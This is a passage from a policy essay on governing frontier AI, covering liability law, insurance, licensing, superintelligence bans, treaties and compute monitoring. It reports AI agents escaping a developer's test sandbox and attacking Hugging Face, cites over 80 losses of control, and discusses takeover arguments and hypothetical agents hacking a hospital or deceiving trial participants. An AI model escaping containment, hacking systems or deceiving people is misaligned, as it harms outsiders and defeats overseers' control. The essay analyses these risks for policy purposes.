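A rule modeled on drug approval would apply too late to address the dangers of internal use. An unsold drug does little harm in its factory, but a developer may use a model extensively before selling it. Biometric Update describes the Hawley–Blumenthal tests as a step before models reach the marketplace, and the MONITOR Act's approval requirement also concerns release. Of the three current federal bills, the SAFE AI Act deals with internal use most directly. On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute went further with a model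 law, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent tests before a company used a system and would ban the most dangerous systems.

Legislators still have to define when internal use begins. Evaluators have to run a model to test it, and in reinforcement learning the model acts in simulated environments during training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so a ban on using untested models would not have stopped them.

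*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the bill, wanted to add containment rules after the attack. A law could require a company to isolate a new model from the internet and let only a small team test it. The company would need good results before giving the model to hundreds of engineers, and better ones before letting agents work unsupervised on important systems.

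Requiring approval only at these few points is more practical than requiring it for every version, because a developer may produce several versions in a week. Companies would still object that it slows their research and exposes secret models to more outsiders. The delay would be shorter if evaluators worked inside the company and prepared their tests before training ended. The objection about secrets is harder to answer, because each additional person who knows a model's weaknesses could leak them.

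A rule on internal use is also difficult to enforce, because officials would have to learn of secret use from computing records, evaluators or employees. Competitors, by contrast, would notice within hours if a company sold an unapproved model. A rule on internal use therefore needs audit access and whistleblower protection, which a rule on release could partly do without.

### Delay, incumbents and political pressure

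Opponents of licensing object first that it would delay safe models. Suppose developers submit 50 models over several years, and one of them is dangerous. Suppose also that the regulator's tests catch a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones. On average, the regulator would stop 0.8 dangerous models and 4.9 safe ones.

If each wrong refusal cost $500 million, the mistakes would cost $2.45 billion in total. The refusals would be worthwhile if the dangerous model would have done more than about $3.1 billion in damage ($2.45 billion ÷ 0.8). But every model has to wait for its review, and if a month's wait cost $100 million per model, that would add $5 billion and raise the break-even damage to about $9.3 billion.

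In this example, the queue costs twice as much as the mistakes, so a regulator could save more by reviewing models while companies are still testing them than by making the tests a little more accurate. An emergency power avoids the queue altogether, but it works only if somebody notices the danger before the model does damage.

Delay also affects companies unequally. A developer with a popular product keeps earning money from its old model while it waits, whereas a startup with one model has to pay its staff and rent computers with no income. Exempting small developers would help until they trained a model large enough for the law to cover. A firm deadline for decisions would help more, though if the regulator's silence counted as approval, it would bring back the problem Khan describes.

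OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 fits the suspicion that licensing favors established companies, but more recent proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic fit it less well. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint would not let CAISI block a release, and Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to court. If these companies expected licensing to protect them from competitors, they would probably be asking for it. They might still prefer a strict rule to a lenient one that small rivals could ignore.

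The most serious objection is that officials could misuse these powers politically, by favouring a friendly company or punishing a critic. On 4 August 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, and four Democratic colleagues complained that oversight was unpredictable and that the standards for judging models were opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks the administration which laws it plans to use to restrict models and which officials decide. Schiff signed the letter, and four months later he proposed a law that would give officials more power over releases. His positions are consistent if the main problem is secrecy, since a statute can name the decision-maker and publish the criteria.

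A statute would not remove the temptation for officials to abuse these powers, and licensing could make abuse harder to detect. An official could hurt a company by leaving its licence application unread and blaming a shortage of staff, whereas an emergency order is a signed document that the company can challenge. Congress could require a written decision on each application by a fixed date, with reasons that a court can review. It could also make emergency orders expire after a few weeks unless a judge renewed them. The government could then act on a suspicion at first but would need evidence to keep a model off the market.

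## Liability and insurance

Under liability law, a developer decides for itself when a model is safe enough to release, and pays damages if the model then injures someone. This doesn't depend on an official noticing the danger in time, as every power to stop a model does. In the United States, most such cases would fall under tort law, which is made mostly by the states and lets people sue over injuries.

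### What a victim has to prove today

Suppose a furniture company tells an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers. The agent, which runs on a large developer's model, breaks into a hospital's purchasing system to look at its prices and knocks the system out for three days. The hospital cancels operations, and one patient becomes permanently disabled.

To win a negligence case against the developer, the patient must prove that it owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable company would have been, that its carelessness caused her injury, and that the law compensates injuries of that kind.

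If an AI model attacks a hospital and a patient is harmed, she will find it hard to prove that the developer was careless. Courts often compare a defendant with the usual practice in its industry, and frontier developers have few settled practices. Her lawyers can demand the developer's testing records once the suit is under way, but they will need expensive experts to interpret them. The developer may also have been careful. Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that nobody knows how to build highly capable systems that are reliably safe. A company could therefore follow every established practice and still release a model that carries out such an attack, and the patient would lose her case.

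Next she has to prove that something the developer did wrong caused the break-in. She may be able to use logs to show that the agent broke in, but that doesn't prove the developer was at fault. If she argues that the developer skipped a test, it can answer that the test would have missed the problem. Her injury must also be a reasonably foreseeable result of what the developer did wrong. If a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospital, the developer could blame the criminal, or argue that the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere.

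The defendants then blame each other. The developer says the furniture company gave the agent too much freedom. The furniture company says it could not have known that the model would hack anyone, and that the employee who wrote the instruction asked only for lower prices. A court can divide the blame between them, but the party most at fault may be the least able to pay.

Courts generally reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, so if the break-in damaged no property, the hospital may recover nothing for the cancelled operations.

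Product liability looks more promising, since a seller may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. But most faults in an AI model are design faults, and many states require the victim of a bad design to show that a reasonable, safer one existed. The two sides would then be arguing again over what good engineers would have done. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. And the rules cover products that a company sells or distributes, which probably excludes models still in testing, such as those behind the Hugging Face break-in.

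### Strict liability and a duty of care

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can cause serious harm however carefully people do them. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that developing frontier AI is similar to activities such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. A court might object that AI is now too common to qualify, though very few companies train frontier models. If the rule applied, an injured person would no longer have to prove that the company was careless, but would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

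A statutory duty of care requires developers to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms. Liability still depends on whether a developer was careless, but developers can no longer argue that they owe strangers nothing. The legislature can also let officials enforce the duty before anyone is hurt. Someone must decide which steps are reasonable, and a developer that took them would not pay for an accident it could not have prevented.

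Weil prefers strict liability partly because it encourages research into new precautions. A company that pays only when it is careless has a reason to adopt established precautions but little reason to look for new ones. If it pays for every accident, it gains by inventing better precautions. Strict liability is also easier for courts, because judges do not have to decide what careful AI engineering looks like.

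In a Lawfare article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. But it could also discourage worthwhile projects, because developers don't receive all the benefits. If a laboratory uses a model to discover a drug, patients get most of the benefit and the developer gets a subscription fee, yet the developer would bear the full cost of any accident. Weil's better answer is that governments should subsidize useful research directly instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers.

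### Disasters too large to pay for

Van der Merwe and his co-authors see tort law as a way to fill gaps until there is proper regulation. Weil would instead put liability at the centre and use regulation to fill the gaps. He contrasts AI with climate change. Greenhouse gas emissions are easy to measure, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station, so a tax on emissions works better than lawsuits. With AI, the danger of a particular decision is hard to measure in advance, but investigators can often trace an accident to a particular system and the people who built it.

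Ordinary damages fail for the largest disasters, however, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer's model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is

1/1,000 × $5 trillion = $5 billion a year.

The developer has $500 billion in assets, so even under strict liability it expects to pay only

1/1,000 × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year.

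Suppose a precaution would remove the danger at a cost of $2 billion a year. Society would gain $3 billion a year from it, but the developer would lose $1.5 billion, so a company that cares only about profit would reject it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters of this kind.

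Weil's remedy is to charge the company for the catastrophe before it happens. Smaller accidents sometimes reveal that something much worse could have occurred. When a victim of such an accident sues, the court would add punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the disaster that the company risked. If the developer in the example has a 10 percent chance each year of a related smaller accident, the court can make up the missing $4.5 billion a year by awarding

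$4.5 billion ÷ 0.1 = $45 billion.

The developer now expects to pay $5 billion a year, the same as the loss to society, so the $2 billion precaution is worth paying for.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million. This calculation is simplified, because the extra $2 billion gives the developer the right incentive only if an accident of this kind was almost certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, the extra damages would have to be $20 billion.

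Even the smaller award is 200 times the harm to the participants, and American courts would be reluctant to approve it. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil notes that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice. The constitutional limit is a more serious obstacle because a statute can't remove it, though judges might accept a formula that a legislature had set in advance. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil calls his proposals much more controversial than his account of existing law.

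### Slow courts, missing accidents and silent companies

A court may take years to reach a judgment, by which time the developer has retired the model. Weil answers that companies respond to the expectation of paying, so legislatures should write liability rules now rather than wait for judges to develop them. That expectation has more influence on managers who plan for distant lawsuits than on founders who think a rival will overtake them within months. For these founders, Weil proposes compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities. The developer would start paying premiums as soon as it deployed the model. If it could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself, it could not deploy. This would give insurers much the same power as a licensing agency, and Weil accepts that the proposal is partly regulation.

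After some catastrophes there would be no functioning court, or nobody left to sue. Damages for smaller accidents avoid this problem, but only if those accidents happen. If the yearly chance of such an accident in the example were 1 percent, the award would have to be $450 billion, almost everything the developer owns. Below 0.9 percent, the developer could not pay an award large enough to correct its incentives.

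Weil concedes that liability works badly without such warnings, though in 2024 he saw no strong reason to expect their absence. Events have since supported him on loss of control. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Weapons are different because the first successful use of an engineered pathogen could itself be the catastrophe. Even when a near miss occurs, it leads to damages only if it injures someone willing to sue.

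A company might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. In the example, it could spend $1 billion a year on monitoring that catches only minor incidents and save $4.5 billion in expected damages. Weil, replying to a reader who raised this problem, said that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the least expensive ways of preventing the smaller accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. The rule is sensible, but juries would have to answer another difficult technical question.

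Juries would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. If the victim's expert says 1 in 1,000 and the company's expert says 1 in 100,000, the right award is $45 billion by the first estimate and $450 million by the second. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He is right about both, but a regulator can revise its estimate each year, while a jury estimates only once, with billions of dollars depending on the result.

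Fear of lawsuits may also make companies secretive. An engineer's memo predicting an accident is strong evidence for a victim's lawyer, so a cautious company may discourage such memos. Strict liability weakens this incentive, because the company has to pay whether or not it knew of the danger and so gains by finding faults early. Weil's punitive damages partly restore the incentive for secrecy, since a jury would use the company's records to estimate the risk. Congress could require companies to keep records and report incidents, but bar victims from using the reports themselves in court. It already has a similar rule for the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, though victims can prove the same facts with other evidence.

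Weil acknowledges other gaps in liability. Courts cannot easily put a dollar value on the harm from election interference. If Meta published a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out something dangerous, no court would hold Meta responsible. American judgments are hard to enforce against foreign developers, and a company may be unable to keep a foreign government's hackers away from its model weights, however much it would owe in damages. Weil would use direct regulation for some of these problems, possibly including open-weight models. With so many gaps, liability seems better suited to supporting safety rules than to being the centre of the policy. It would mainly reward precautions that the rules don't require.

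### Insurers as regulators

Insurance can make people less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, an effect known as moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asks when insurers reduce harm despite this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain business from an insurance requirement, though it did not fund the research.

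Insurers can influence customers by charging more for risky behaviour, leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting operations, requiring particular precautions or refusing to sell a policy. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. But insurers have often failed to reduce risk in these ways. They have set premiums too low to win customers, accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions, and even encouraged customers to hide information.

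Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where other pressures on a company are weakest. If a chatbot gives customers bad tax advice, they will complain and leave, so its developer already has a reason to improve it. Insurers can add little there, or for small risks generally. But a hospital attacked by an AI agent may never have been the developer's customer, so it can't put pressure on the developer by leaving. Trout therefore considers the case for insurance strongest for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. A developer may neglect these because it could not pay for them anyway, because it is racing its rivals, or because its founders are too optimistic. It may also do too little safety research because competitors would share the benefits.

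Ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes, so Trout does not expect the market to cover them without help. He proposes a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single specialized mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A single insurer has no competitor to undercut, and the members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. He would also hold developers liable without proof of fault, or hold a single party liable for each accident, so that insurers know whose behaviour to watch. He warns against a broad requirement with low coverage that many kinds of policy could satisfy.

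Insurance cannot fully cover the largest AI disasters. A $50 billion policy would greatly increase what a startup with $1 billion in assets could pay its victims, but it would cover only 1 percent of a $5 trillion disaster. A developer with $500 billion in assets could already pay $50 billion without insurance, so the benefit of insuring it would have to come from the insurer's inspections. The insurer would have no history of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums, but it could still check whether a company guards its model weights and tests its sandboxes. These are the kind of verifiable questions that auditors handle best.

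A government backstop, in which taxpayers cover losses above some amount, can persuade private insurers to cover risks they would otherwise avoid. Insurers withdrew from terrorism coverage after the September 2001 attacks, and Congress brought them back the next year by promising to share very large losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear operators to buy insurance and limits their liability beyond that coverage. Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggested this law as a possible model for AI.

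A promised rescue could make companies less careful, which Trout calls "charity hazard". If Congress limited the developer's liability to $50 billion in the earlier example, the company would expect to pay only $50 million a year for a risk that costs society $5 billion. Weil opposes the nuclear model for this reason. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so regulators can enforce good practice even when the operator's liability is limited. Nobody can yet write equivalent rules for very capable AI, so Weil wants developers to keep bearing the risk of the worst outcomes. If Congress offers a backstop, it should charge each developer a fee that rises with the danger, because otherwise taxpayers would subsidize the riskiest models.

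### The federal proposals

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act's liability clause on models' unintended actions "ambitious". It would apparently let the patient in the furniture company example sue the developer without proving carelessness, because nobody intended the agent to break into a hospital. The clause also seems to apply to a model in testing, since it refers to what the model does, not to a product someone bought.

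The clause's scope depends on how courts read the word "unintended". If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital, the criminal intends the attack but the developer does not. A court that looked at the user's intention might find that the clause did not apply, and the developer would then escape liability for much of the misuse that legislators fear. Unless the bill adds punitive damages or compulsory insurance, the clause would also not make a developer with $500 billion any more willing to buy the $2 billion precaution.

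Senate negotiators considered a duty of care in September 2026. Stan describes talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The duty would require companies with the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators also debated letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue over a breach. Cruz said he was working on biological and nuclear threats, and a duty limited to those would not have covered the summer's hacking.

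| Rule | What the patient would have to prove | What officials could do before an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness, cause and injury | Little |
| Product liability | A defect, cause and injury | Little |
| SAFE AI Act's liability clause | Apparently an unintended action by the model, cause and injury | Nothing under this clause, though other parts of the bill let them block a model |
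| Senate duty of care | Unclear whether the patient could sue | Demand proof of reasonable steps, under one option |

A duty of care and strict liability could work together. Officials could enforce the duty against a developer that had not yet hurt anyone, and strict liability would compensate the victims of accidents that reasonable steps had failed to prevent.

Lori Trahan has offered a third proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Dean Ball's plan, by contrast, would shield certified developers from lawsuits.

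### California's suit against OpenAI

State attorneys general have sued OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. Florida sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 for negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance, among other claims (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

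California's suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, is more relevant to catastrophic risk because it concerns the testing of unreleased models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, ran them in a flawed environment, and for weeks ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only days later, when Hugging Face reported it. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and compares AI with cars and toys, saying the law for all three is "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

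Bonta's two legal claims avoid most of the patient's difficulties. The first is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, so the state does not have to find an injured person and prove what that person lost. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. If a court agrees, it can order OpenAI to end the danger, possibly by changing how it tests models. The second claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by telling the public that it tested models under strict control.

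The nuisance claim is uncertain because courts disagree about how far the doctrine extends beyond its original uses against blocked roads and polluted rivers. California's courts let local governments use it against companies that had promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that it could not be used to make Johnson & Johnson pay for the opioid crisis. A judge might also decide that an attack that has ended is not a continuing nuisance. Bonta responds to this objection by citing more than 80 losses of control.

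The claim about misleading statements is more familiar to courts and easier to prove with documents. But its penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how many violations the court counts. Eighty incidents would cost OpenAI up to $200,000, while a misleading statement to each of a million users could cost up to $2.5 billion. Neither claim would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own case.

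OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, that reply could help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it also makes it harder for the company to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

The investigation behind the suit gives some evidence of whether legal pressure makes companies more or less open. OpenAI told the state there had been more than 80 losses of control. But *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over anything it withheld.

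## Limits on development and international agreements

Approval before release does not cover a model that its developer is still testing, as the Hugging Face attack showed. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adds that developers use their most capable versions internally, where regulation is among the weakest. Some researchers conclude that the law should limit what companies build or how fast they build it.

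### The argument for stopping earlier

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Engineers do not write a model's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers.
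2. Training rewards behaviour, whatever goal produces it, so a model may act as its developer wishes only in situations that resemble its training. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people then invented sweeteners that supply none.
3. A superintelligence could pursue almost any goal better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off.
4. Developers can test their safety methods only on models too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time on a model that could, because nobody would survive to correct a mistake.

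If this is right, the danger begins once such a system exists and can reach a network, so approval before sale would come too late. One careless company anywhere would be enough to create that danger.

The last step is the most open to challenge. If abilities grow gradually, developers may learn enough from each model to control the next one. The summer's incidents support the book's claim that agents can behave in ways their developers did not intend, but they provide little evidence about whether a more capable system would try to kill anyone.

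In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers can change the odds of an AI disaster. In his view, the risk depends heavily on how carefully they train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks a slowdown is useful because it gives careful developers more time. Yudkowsky and Soares think that extra care cannot make current methods safe, and that a slowdown therefore helps only if it leads to a halt.

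A broader group supported a prohibition in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama on national security. They called for a prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Signatories did not have to accept the book's prediction, since someone who thought disaster fairly unlikely could still want proof of safety first. But the statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or how to measure the public's consent.

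*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a more detailed plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years while countries build institutions that could supervise it. In the meantime, governments would ban some of the developments that could lead to it, including AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment. A legislator could apply the ban on systems that can break out without knowing what a superintelligence is. That ban would have covered the agents that escaped OpenAI's sandbox, although OpenAI found out what they could do only by running them.

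Some developers have promised to stop development if a system became too dangerous. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes statements to this effect from Meta and OpenAI and a similar pledge that Anthropic made in 2023, and complains that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to honour them. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, OpenAI has since halted a rollout, and Anthropic has delayed the main training stage of its next model by at least six weeks. These pauses set the companies back, but the companies chose when to pause and for how long.

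### A ban, a speed limit and a treaty

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company.

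Several employees of leading developers endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The bill had little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

In March, Sanders had proposed a cruder limit, a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Congress, 2026). The rule would be simple to enforce because officials can easily see data centres being built. But it would not restrict existing data centres, and companies could use those more efficiently or rent others abroad.

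The SAFE AI Act takes a more flexible approach. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the first bill to directly address recursive self-improvement. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or bounds on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would not have to use either power, so the law's restrictions could vary greatly depending on how cautious its director is.

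Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in American laws, and monitor training between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could go on using existing AI products. Because the governments would not trust each other, verification takes up much of the text and would proceed in steps:

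- Each country finds its AI chips and moves every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities.
- Inspectors count the chips, and monitors at the factories record new ones.
- Inspectors check what the chips are doing, so that a facility that claims to be answering customers' questions is not training a model.
- Governments ban research that would make dangerous training cheaper or harder to detect, and they rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to find it.
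- Members respond to violations, at first with diplomatic and economic pressure and in the last resort with sabotage or force.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests starting with domestic rules and extending them abroad. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level is developed.

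### Whether a statute can define superintelligence

Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a system is a superintelligence if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes undermining the US government.

The definition does not specify which humans AI is compared with. A model might do better than an average adult at most written tasks but worse than a specialist at nearly all of them. The word "match" also makes the ban much wider than its name suggests, because it covers AI that is only as good as people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders announced the bill on the day OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count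 as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI able to do most intellectual work as well as a person. If Brockman was right, the bill might have required the new department to supervise the destruction of a product already on sale. If he was exaggerating, a prosecutor would need some other way to decide whether the ban covered Astra.

Benchmarks would not settle whether an AI system counts as superintelligent. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, calls the bill naive about the difficulty of measuring AI and worries that authoritarians could exploit the resulting ambiguity. He objects even though he wants an AI agency and possibly a pause lasting years. The bill's prison terms make precision more important, since American courts can strike down a criminal law that fails to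 tell people what it forbids.

The October statement refers more narrowly to AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No existing product clearly meets that description, but a company might not learn that its new model does until after training it, when Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be too late.

Marcus prefers wording from Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers keep building narrow tools and systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. To build something more capable, they would first have to demonstrate "with high assurance" to an independent authority that they could control it. Officials would compare a planned system with existing ones, so they would not have to identify a superintelligence. No auditor can yet give high assurance about a frontier model, so Aguirre's rule would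 begin as a pause. It improves on the bill because developers could end the pause by solving the safety problem, without waiting for Congress to repeal a ban.

### Recursive self-improvement and ordinary research

There is no obvious point at which using AI to build AI becomes recursive self-improvement. Programmers have used software to write better software for decades. Using AI to build AI ranges from an engineer accepting a model's suggestion for one line of code to a company's agents choosing experiments, running them and training the next model unattended.

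The SAFE AI Act would regulate oversight, and its effect would depend heavily on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 50 changes a day to a company's code, and 100 engineers have to approve them. Each engineer would have to review 500 changes in an eight-hour day, with less than a minute for each. The company could still truthfully report that a human approved every change. A useful rule would have to specify which decisions need careful review, such as starting a large training run or giving agents new permissions, and how much time and information the reviewer must have.

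Limits on capability growth are hard to design because a model's many abilities improve at different rates. A company could stay within a limit on programming while its model improved sharply in biology. It could also keep measured growth low by testing the model poorly.

Mehta borrows a possible measure from banking, where regulators make banks hold more capital when lending grows too fast. It estimates how much damage a model could do as

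compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach,

with autonomy and reach each between 0 and 1. If the total for the leading developers rose quickly, safety requirements would tighten for all of them. A model in a perfect sandbox would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of reach for very capable models, a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face attack. Estimates of autonomy would still be open to argument.

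A waiting period is easier to check. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh. State Senator Josh Becker put a similar rule into a California bill, SB 27, on 7 December. The bill would bar a very large developer from using a new model to automate frontier AI research for a set period, whose length is still blank. During that period, the developer could still train and test the model, sell access to it and use it for security. An inspector would have to establish when the developer last changed the model's weights and which model the agents were running, and can determine both from computer logs.

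The effect depends on how fast development has become. Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each new model and needs each one to start building the next.

| Waiting period | New models a year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.1 |
| 14 days | 4.9 |
| 60 days | 3.0 |
| 90 days | 2.4 |

If each model took a year to build, a 90-day wait would reduce the number of models built per year only from 1 to 0.8. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is slow and restrains it most if AI systems begin to improve each other quickly, which is the situation its supporters fear.

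Becker's bill would also cap the share of a developer's computing power that goes into frontier research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, hope that the two rules together might gain about a year, an estimate they call quite optimistic. A percentage cap weakens as a company's computing power grows. If the cap cut research from 60 to 30 percent of a company's computing power, and the company doubled its total within a year, research would have as much computing power as before.

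Lifland and colleagues acknowledge other ways around the bill. It exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and they suspect that a new small model may already be better than the older, larger one that the waiting period allows. A startup could do research with a developer's newest model and sell the results back to the developer. Developers could also choose the accounting method that makes their research share look smallest, and independent checks on their figures would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption for small models. Closing the other gaps requires an inspector with access to records well before 2028.

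### Monitoring chips and data centres

A limit on computing power is enforceable only if governments know where the chips are and what they are doing. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and typically manages about 40 percent of that during training. Reaching the draft treaty's limit with one chip would take

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 79 years.

Sixteen chips would need about five years, which helps explain why the treaty doesn't cover smaller clusters. But 1,000 chips could do the same work in 29 days.

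Violations are harder to hide when the limit is higher. Training with 10²⁶ operations in a month takes about 100,000 of these chips, which use about 140 megawatts, including cooling. A government would struggle to hide the power lines and cooling equipment from satellites. A thousand chips use about 1.4 megawatts, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes, and could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Satellites could therefore help enforce a limit near today's American threshold, but inspectors would have to track individual chips from the factory to enforce the treaty's much lower limit.

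Tracking advanced AI chips is more feasible than tracking most goods. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's supply, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. New chips could carry hardware that reports their location, but millions of older chips are already in use, and their owners may have poor records. Hashim and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in early December that he had been unaware of Nvidia chips being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there. A treaty body would have to count chips itself if the seller's count of its own exports is in dispute.

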